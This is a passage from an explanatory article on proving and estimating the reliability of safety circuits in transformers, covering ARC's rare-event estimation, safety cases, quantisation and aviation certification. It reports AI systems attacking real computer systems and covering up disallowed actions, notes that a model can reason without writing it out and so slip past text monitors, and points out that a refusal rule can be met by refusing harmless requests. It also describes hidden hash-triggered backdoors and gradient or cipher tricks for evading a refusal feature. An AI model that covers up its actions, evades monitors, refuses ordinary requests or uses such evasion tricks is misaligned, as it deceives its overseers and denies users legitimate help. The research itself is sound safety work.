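Between a test and a universal proof lies a theorem about nearly all inputs. Alex Gibson has used the probabilistic method, a standard tool of combinatorics, to derive such bounds for toy transformers. A model may rely on a fact that is true of nearly all inputs but not of every one. A proof that needs the fact to hold everywhere then fails, even though the model works almost all the time. The remedy is to bound the probability of the exceptions and count them all as errors. If the model is right whenever the fact holds, then

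accuracy ≥ 1 − Pr(exception)

For example, suppose the gate contributes 50 points and the rest of the model contributes a sum of 100 terms, one for each token in the prompt. Each term lies between −1 and 1, and for a randomly drawn token it averages 0. The worst possible sum is −100, so a worst-case proof fails. If the tokens are independent, however, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of bounded random quantities, gives

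Pr(sum ≤ −t) ≤ exp(−t² / 200)

For t = 50, the right-hand side is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the gate provably fails on at most four in a million random prompts. A test would need about 800,000 random prompts with no failures to support the same figure, and then only with 95 percent confidence, whereas this bound is certain for the stated distribution.

The proof does not list the exceptions, though some are easy to guess. For example, a user who finds a token with a term of −1 can repeat it 100 times. The bound also requires the tokens to be independent, and tokens in ordinary text are not.

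The crosscoder proof described earlier requires the feature strengths for every text in the dataset. Gross told Filan that the proof could use a sample of the texts instead, which would take less computation but make the theorem a statistical statement about the dataset.

### Presuming independence

In the Hoeffding example, independence follows from how the prompts are drawn. But thousands of quantities deep inside a network depend on the same prompt in ways that nobody has worked out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the principle of treating such quantities as independent until someone gives a reason they are not. The resulting heuristic argument produces a best estimate that later arguments can revise.

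Mathematicians have long reasoned like this about open problems. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem that Erdős and Ulam made decades before anyone proved the theorem. Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, show how the revisions work. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If N and N + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln N)². Summing this probability over the numbers below one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

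But the two events are linked, because if N is an odd prime, N + 2 is also odd. This doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 12,500. Correcting similarly for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate to about 9,400, and correcting for divisibility by 5 lowers it to about 8,800. Correcting for all primes gives about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169.

The first correction was valid, but it moved the estimate further from the truth. A sound bound avoids this problem because a prover can always keep the best one found so far. A heuristic estimate may be too high or too low at any stage, and someone who wants a low number could present only the corrections that lower it. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any general procedure can accept the valid arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

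The approach is appealing because of how it handles noise, which Gross described to Filan as the biggest obstacle to larger proofs. In the largest-number model, an estimate that treated the leftover noise as random came much closer to the noise's real effect than the easily computed worst-case bound did.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since applied these ideas to rare failures. Wu and Hilton, also at ARC, studied how likely a particular token is to get the highest score when the prompt comes from a stated distribution, a question that fits the DELETE gate well.

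The researchers tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight distributions in which each token of the prompt is drawn independently, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. For each combination of model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens that were the model's top prediction on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 prompts. They established the true rates by running the model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have produced no instance of the target token.

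Two of their methods search for prompts that trigger the target. They draw prompts from an altered distribution q, which favours likely triggers, and then correct for the alteration:

Pr(target) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if x triggers the target, otherwise 0]

Here p(x) is the original probability of the prompt. If q produces the forty-fold DELETE prompt once in 100 draws, each hit counts as only 10⁻¹⁹⁸. The correction is exact, but it can help only if the search finds a trigger.

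Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), does not need one. It splits the final vector of each run into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would rank the target first.

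The search methods gave the best estimates, QLD came next, and a simpler method that fitted a bell curve barely improved on guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because some triggers are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. No known search can find an input with a given hash, but anyone who treats the hash as random can estimate the probability of that hash at 2⁻²⁵⁶.

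But uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². X and Y are uncorrelated, but assuming they are independent gives a probability of 2/9 that X = 0 and Y = 1, which can never happen. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that assuming independence mostly makes QLD's estimates of rare events too high, while the search methods often return exactly zero for the rarest targets.

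The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method samples final-layer vectors from a distribution fitted to the model's activity and moves them towards the failure step by step. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat QLD on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate.

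For a safety component, an estimate that is too high causes unnecessary work, but an estimate of zero could persuade someone to deploy a gate that fails. This favours QLD, which tends to overestimate, but QLD provides no guarantee because its estimate may still be too low on some target tokens.

### Estimates without running the model

In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set the more specific goal of estimating any network's average output, given a suitable explanation of its structure, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it can't rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, if a model outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs, that alone is no reason to expect a 1 on any other input.

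ARC illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating each condition separately would take about three million in total.

ARC's main results so far concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of an untrained MLP from its weights alone. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU can be calculated without test inputs as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The inputs to the next layer are weighted sums of many such outputs,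 so they also roughly follow bell curves. The method computes their means, variances and correlations layer by layer, along with higher-order cumulants, which describe departures from the bell curve.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, the best versions of its estimation method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These reductions are in arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling does.

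The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input exceeds 3, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. If that many sampled runs produced no such event, they would only put the rate below about 1 in 1,900. The method's typical error was under 30 percent for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and it beat all the alternatives down to nearly 1 in 57 million. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods for random problems in geometry and logic. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random MLPs.

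Trained networks are much harder to analyse than random ones. In a random network, departures from the bell curve are small and follow known patterns, but training can make particular high-order terms important, and someone has to identify them. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models for practising this. One recurrent network with 10 parameters picks the smaller of two numbers. The researchers analysed its weights and derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that finds the second-largest of three numbers. They have not yet managed to understand a version for ten numbers, which has 432 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 Small. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that version's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

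In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates about a 10 percent chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. Nobody can currently predict from a leading model's weights how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems, even though this is easy to measure by running the model.

### When the presumption fails

If one hidden feature of the model triggers all three conditions in the example, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ rather than the estimated 10⁻¹⁸. The estimate is then too low by a factor of a trillion, even though the probability it used for each condition was accurate. An attacker looks for inputs on which several safeguards fail together, and the presumption of independence is false on those inputs.

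ARC researcher Michael Winer accepts in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that an estimator built on such presumptions could perform terribly. ARC's working assumption is that every large failure has a structural reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice. But Winer says the researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

The structure may also be impossible to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights can be scrambled in the same way, no method of analysis will work in every case. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it appears. An engineer who adds a gate to a model that someone else trained would usually have no such record.

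Even a perfectly accurate estimate may not protect the gate. Suppose someone hid a rule that makes the model output DELETE whenever the SHA-256 hash of the prompt equals a stored value. On random prompts, the rule would fire with probability about 10⁻⁷⁷, and a good estimator would return that number. But if that person computed the stored value from a phrase they chose, they can trigger the rule whenever they like by entering that phrase.

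An average failure rate can rule out such triggers only if it is extremely small. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives some probability to every input that could occur in use. If every prompt has a probability of at least w, a single failing prompt makes the failure rate at least w, so proving that the rate is below w proves that no prompt fails. For prompts of 200 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, w is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the hidden rule, at 10⁻⁷⁷, would be far above the limit. This proof requires a sound upper bound on the failure rate, which an estimate that assumes independence does not provide.

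## What would have to be verified before anyone relied on such a component

A proof about a circuit is one step in a longer argument. An operator who drops other safeguards because a circuit is "verified" also relies on the wording of the specification, the hardware that runs the model and the software that checked the proof. In rail and nuclear engineering, developers set out such an argument in a safety case, a document that ties each claim about a system to its evidence. A safety case for a component inside a transformer would need nine claims.

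| | Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The specification captures the property that people care about | Expert review, attempts to cause harm without breaking the rule, incident reports |
| 2 | The declared domain covers what deployment will present, including hostile inputs | A filter that rejects everything outside the domain, logs of real use |
| 3 | The trigger fires whenever it should | A proof if the condition has an exact definition, otherwise labelled tests and attacks |
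| 4 | Once triggered, the circuit responds correctly | A proof from the circuit's weights |
| 5 | Later layers do not undo the response | A sound bound on everything downstream |
| 6 | No bypass yields the forbidden output | A sound bound on the rest of the model, or enforcement in the last step |
| 7 | The result holds for the rounded arithmetic and compressed weights of the running model | An error analysis, or a proof about the deployed version itself |
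| 8 | The deployed weights are the ones in the proof | Hashes, change control, a new proof after every update |
| 9 | The checking software is sound | Certificates that an independent program confirms, or a verified checker |

All nine claims have to hold, and doubts about them can add up. If an auditor gives each claim a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 9 percent. A machine-checked proof can bring one of those chances close to zero but doesn't affect the others. If the proof of the circuit's response is flawless but there is a 5 percent chance that the specification doesn't capture the intended property, the argument still has at least a 5 percent chance of failing.

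### A refusal circuit and its trigger

The DELETE gate has an exact trigger, because a short program can search a prompt for the approval code. Suppose that an engineer instead wants a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have found a feature in the model, a direction v in the residual stream, that is active on requests for help with weapons and poisons. The engineer's circuit compares v · s(x) with a threshold θ, where s(x) is the stream at the end of prompt x. Above the threshold, it adds 10 points to the score of the token that opens a refusal. The margin is now that token's score minus the score of its strongest rival, and c(x) and r(x) are again the contributions of the circuit and of the rest of the model. The argument needs three implications for every x in D:

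x is a dangerous request ⇒ v · s(x) > θ

v · s(x) > θ ⇒ c(x) ≥ 10

v · s(x) > θ ⇒ r(x) > −10

Together they ensure that the model opens its answer to every dangerous request with a refusal. The implications about c(x) and r(x) contain only numbers that the network computes, so a prover can at least state them exactly. The proof about c(x) may be short, but the proof about r(x) is much harder, because r(x) depends on the later layers, which may weaken the response, and on every bypass, such as the second route to the right quotation mark in Somani's frozen weights. For example, a request in the form of a story might activate the heads that continue stories, and their effect might outweigh the refusal.

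Nobody can turn "dangerous request", the premise of the implication about the trigger, into a formula. The feature's meaning comes from training examples, which don't settle every new case. The engineer could define a dangerous request as one on which the feature exceeds θ. The implication is then true by definition, and the theorem becomes "the model refuses whenever its danger feature is active". This would be worth proving, because an attacker could then succeed only by keeping the feature from exceeding θ. But it offers no protection when a dangerous request leaves the feature inactive. If the engineer used a second classifier as the definition, the proof would show only that two learned functions agree. A list of requests labelled by experts is an exact definition, but it covers only those requests.

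The evidence for the trigger must therefore come largely from tests. Suppose experts identify 3,000 dangerous requests in a random sample of a service's traffic, and the feature fires on all of them. By the 3/n rule, the miss rate is below one in 1,000 for requests like these. But people who want help with a poison may phrase their requests differently, for instance in a cipher. If they have the weights, they can also use gradients to search for wording that keeps the request intact but brings v · s(x) below θ.

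More readable features would make such tests more convincing. The interpretability company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the evidence. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations increased the loss by only 2.9 percent, most neurons seem to fire for a single kind of reason, and automatically written explanations help predict when they fire. These findings describe typical behaviour on a dataset. Even if an explanation is right on 99.9 percent of texts, a prover has no definition to check the other 0.1 percent against.

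### The specification and the domain

Even with a perfect trigger, the specification might be wrong. The condition m(x) > 0 covers only the first token of the answer, and a model can begin with "I'm sorry" and then explain the procedure. The engineer could extend the rule to the whole answer, but would then have to define dangerous text as well as dangerous requests. The rule also misses a user who splits one dangerous request into ten questions, each of which a chemistry teacher would answer.

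A specification that contains only prohibitions has a further defect, because a chatbot that refuses everything satisfies it. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore sets a lower bound on behaviour as well as an upper one:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

For the chatbot, L_system is the set of conversations it can produce, L_max is the set it is allowed to produce, and L_min is the set it must be able to produce, such as those explaining which household cleaners people should never mix. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the feature wrongly fires on 1 percent of harmless requests. The service would then refuse about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one, without breaking the rule the engineer proved. Gopinath notes that a certificate establishes only what its specification expresses, and considers choosing the bounds a task for people and institutions.

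If the theorem holds for every input in its domain, including hostile ones, the operator only has to keep other inputs out. For example, ordinary code can reject prompts longer than 200 tokens before they reach the model. The same check has to cover documents the model retrieves and results its tools return, because attackers can plant text there. If the theorem is only about average behavior, the operator also has to show that future requests will resemble the tested ones, and attackers have reason to send requests that don't.

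Aviation engineers call the declared domain of a machine-learning component its operational design domain. For a camera system, it might specify ranges of altitude, light and weather. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to confirm that their test data cover the whole domain and to evaluate the model on every pair of the domain's parameters. Ten parameters with five ranges each make 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of ranges, so there are 1,125 combinations to test, which is manageable. Nobody has a comparably short list of parameters for a domain that includes everything a person might type.

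### Rounding and compressed weights

Most of the proofs described so far treat the network as a formula over exact numbers, while a deployed model rounds after nearly every operation. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, this format can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. The result depends on the order of the additions, which on a graphics processor can change with the number of requests it handles at once.

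Rounding a number to bfloat16 can change it by up to one part in 256, or about 0.4 percent. An output score is a sum of products aᵢbᵢ. If both factors in each product are off by that much, the score can be off by about 0.8 percent of Σ|aᵢbᵢ|, even if the additions are exact. Σ|aᵢbᵢ| may be far larger than the score itself, because positive and negative products cancel. If it is 100 for each of two scores, each score can be off by 0.8 points and the margin between them by 1.6, which is enough to reverse a proved margin of 1. Rounding in earlier layers adds errors that grow from layer to layer, as described before.

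Operators often quantise a model to save memory, storing its weights with far fewer digits. A four-bit weight has 16 possible values. If these are evenly spaced from −0.7 to 0.7, they are 0.093 apart, and rounding changes a weight by at most 0.047. For a neuron that reads a vector of 768 entries, all of size 1, rounding could change the weighted sum by as much as 36. If the rounding errors are independent and random, the change is typically about 0.75, but a prover who starts from the original weights has to allow for 36.

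The quantised weights are also known constants, so the prover can start from them instead. The checking program that Gross and colleagues wrote for the largest-number model, for instance, returns a valid bound for any weights of the right shape. Quantisation breaks the guarantee only if someone proves a theorem about the original model and then deploys the quantised one. Rounding during the computation still needs its own error bound, unless the domain is small enough for the engineer to run every input on the deployed system and that system computes the same way each time.

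EASA treats the trained model and the deployed one as separate objects for much the same reasons. Developers must identify every conversion and optimisation made after training and verify that none has damaged the properties they established. EASA expects this to require specialised techniques, such as formal methods. Developers must also assess how differences between the training and deployment hardware could affect the model, unless they verify all its properties on the deployment hardware. EASA acknowledges that the existing guidance for graphics processors is inadequate, partly because their internal scheduling is not always deterministic.

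### Changes to the weights

Fine-tuning changes the constants in the theorem, so the proof no longer applies to the new model. Even a small update can erase a proved margin of 2 points. If fine-tuning moves the output vectors of two tokens in GPT-2 Small by a length of 0.05 each, the margin between them can change by up to 2 × 0.05 × 28 = 2.8 points, where 28 is the limit on the final vector's length given earlier. Changes in earlier layers are harder to bound.

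Repeating a check may be quick, as with the quote circuit, where it took about a minute. But fine-tuning can destroy the regularity that made the proof possible, and the design work then has to be redone. Somani's guarantee that training added no new bypass depends on every weight outside the program heads staying frozen, so it no longer holds once someone fine-tunes the whole model. A new tokenizer can invalidate a proof without changing any weight, and so can a switch to random sampling if the rule is about the top-scoring token.

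EASA does not currently accept systems that continue to learn in operation. Developers who adapt an existing model to a new task by further training have to meet all the objectives for learning and implementation again. Gopinath gives the model, its assumptions, both behavioural bounds and the certificate a single version number. A record of an update identifies the new version, but someone still has to prove that the update preserves the bounds.

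An auditor who has the files can compare their hash with the one in the certificate, but a customer who reaches the model over the internet cannot, and might receive answers from a cheaper or altered model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem cryptographically. The provider publicly commits to a set of weights and attaches to each response a proof that the committed model produced it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Such a proof would support the claim that the right weights are running, but it would be equally valid for weights that break safety rules.

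### The checking software

The proof relies on several programs. One exports the weights, another turns them and the specification into constraints, and a solver looks for a violation. If the exporter omits a constant from one layer, the solver can produce a valid proof about a different network from the one in use. Somani guards against this by running the original model code on all inputs and comparing its results with those of the exact version.

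A certificate that a separate program can check removes the need to trust the solver. But if the constraints describe the wrong network, even a valid certificate proves nothing about the right one. An auditor can look for such mistakes by planting faults, for instance reversing the sign of a weight so that the property fails, and checking whether the tool reports a violation. Proving the tools correct would give stronger assurance, but has usually taken too much expert labour. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team argues that language models are now making formal verification of software feasible at a much larger scale. Of the nine claims, AI could probably help most with establishing the soundness of the checker.

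### How other industries certify critical parts

Aircraft manufacturers have decades of experience with software whose failure can kill people. Under DO-178C, the main standard for such software since 2011, developers assign each program a level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could do. They must meet 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could bring down the aircraft, and 26 for Level D. Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test that code against the requirement.

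At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program blocks a command when the approval code is missing and the command is DELETE, three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false while the other is true. An engineer would learn almost nothing about a transformer by meeting this requirement. The program that runs a transformer is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a single prompt executes nearly all of it. The behaviour depends on the weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

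DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if they justify that the method is sound and state its assumptions. They still have to test the compiled program on the target computer. If they use a verification tool's output in place of their own checks, they may also have to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works. Functional safety standards, which cover protective systems such as emergency shutdowns in factories, have similar provisions. ISO/IEC (2025) lists the general standard IEC 61508, the automotive standard ISO 26262 and the railway standard EN 50128 among those that recommend formal verification for safety-critical software.

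Tests alone could not provide enough evidence. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Certification therefore relies heavily on how developers built and checked the software. For 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, someone other than the author must do the checking. EASA applies a similar principle to the data for machine learning. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training or validation sets, and developers may need a new test set if they revise the model after seeing the results.

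Developers can also get credit for redundancy. Under the aviation guideline ARP4754, if a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail, developers may build both to Level B, or one to Level A and the other to Level C. Under IEC 61508, two sufficiently independent elements can together count as one element of the next higher level. In both cases, developers have to justify the independence.

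Before anyone relied on a refusal circuit with an external classifier as a backup, they would have to verify how often both miss the same dangerous request, which would be difficult. Suppose each misses one dangerous request in 1,000. If the misses were independent, one in a million would get past both. Engineers in functional safety often assume that a fraction β of hardware failures affects both parts at once. Under the same model with β = 0.1, about one dangerous request in 10,000 would get past both. If developers train the circuit's feature and the classifier on the same examples, β may be much higher, and an attacker can look for requests that both miss.

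Developing programs separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### Machine learning in aviation

The concept paper covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A refusal circuit in a language model could not at present meet several of its requirements. For example, developers who reuse an existing model are supposed to deactivate the functions they do not need, but a chatbot's unwanted abilities share weights with the useful ones, so nobody knows how to switch them off cleanly. EASA considers formal methods promising for demonstrating robustness, but notes that in current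 research they appear to be "limited to local evaluations". This is true of transformers, where verifiers can certify only tiny regions around individual prompts.

Developers must also provide a bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data. One classical bound on this gap is

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension d is the largest number of examples that models of this type can label in every possible way. With d = 1 million, n = 10 million and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.55, so a model that made no errors on its training data could still be wrong on up to 55 percent of new cases. That guarantee is close to useless. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks, and suggests deriving a bound from a large separate test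 set in the meantime. That bound applies to the average error on inputs like those in the test set.

These requirements are still guidance rather than law. On 10 November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). A joint committee founded in 2019 has been writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which SAE International (2025) expected to publish in June 2026. The first version will cover only models trained by supervised learning and then frozen, according to The Air Current.

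Researchers in the United States also describe a lack of accepted methods. Neogi (2025), in *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, warns that without suitable ways to assure AI components, developers face uneconomically high costs and safety may suffer catastrophically. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. Aircraft certifiers at least know what a correct landing looks like, but anyone certifying the refusal circuit would have no comparable definition of a correct refusal.

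### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers think proofs should eventually cover an AI system's effects on the world, not just its outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

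In the file-system example, the world model would describe what each command does to the files, so overwriting a file with an empty one would count as destroying it. The verifier could check each command against the world model before the command runs, so it would not have to analyze the network, just as a mask on the output scores does not.

Critics doubt that anyone can write down the hazards that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for deriving strong guarantees. Even with such rules, a prover would need more accurate data about initial conditions than anyone is likely to have. For the refusal circuit, a world model would have to predict what a particular reader will do with a paragraph about chemistry.

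Advocates can reply that an inexact world model is acceptable if it errs by overestimating danger, which makes the system less useful but keeps the guarantee sound. This is a good answer for a chemical plant's controller, because engineers know which temperatures and pressures to avoid. It is less convincing for a general chatbot, because a world model that overestimates danger enough to rule out every poisoning might also prevent the chatbot from discussing most of chemistry.

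In an essay on the endgame for mechanistic interpretability, Somani argues that trying to prove that a leading model never produces harmful output will lead to vacuous results or false confidence. Somani recommends proving exact claims over bounded domains instead. Similarly, programmers can prove that particular routines use memory safely, even though nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash.

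One objection is that dangerous inputs may lie outside the declared domain, where the solver found a counterexample to the quote circuit. Somani responds by making the domain part of the claim and publishing the counterexample, so that users can see where the guarantee ends. That is honest, but anyone using the circuit as a safety component still has to deal with inputs outside the domain.

In a recent argument for proofs about whole systems, Gopinath proposes dividing a system into nested components, each with conditions it must preserve whenever its state changes. A theorem checked in Lean shows that if every component and every connection meets its conditions, the whole system stays within its overall specification. While the system runs, many copies of Lean would check proposed steps before they take effect. Gopinath accepts that engineers would also have to prove that the running software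 and its effects on the outside world match the mathematical model. Critics consider something close to this proof infeasible.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that any current approach will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He still thinks interpretability research is worth funding because it can help with earlier systems. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A universal theorem would address that problem because it can rule out a failure, though only one that its specification describes.

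The two sides disagree more about some rules than others. A rule such as "no destructive command reaches the file system" needs only a small world model, and even a sceptic could accept a proof of it. For "never help with harm", every approach relies on somebody's judgement of what counts as harm, whether in the labels used to train a feature or in the text of a specification. It is still unclear how many serious hazards engineers can turn into rules of the first type. One way to do this is to limit what an AI agent can do, so that they can prove something about its permissions instead of its intentions.

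### Where the laboratories stand

The leading interpretability teams have been moving away from the complete explanations that compact proofs of a whole model would need. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's team, describes a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems the team can tackle directly and measure progress on. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Anthropic's team had long aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In the year before the update, it turned to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of detail.

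Some of the reasons for examining a model's internal activity are practical. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it is doing. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have progressed faster, and Anthropic already uses them in its monitoring, though Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Such a monitor could reveal cases in which the refusal circuit's trigger failed to fire, but finding no failures would not prove that the trigger always fires.
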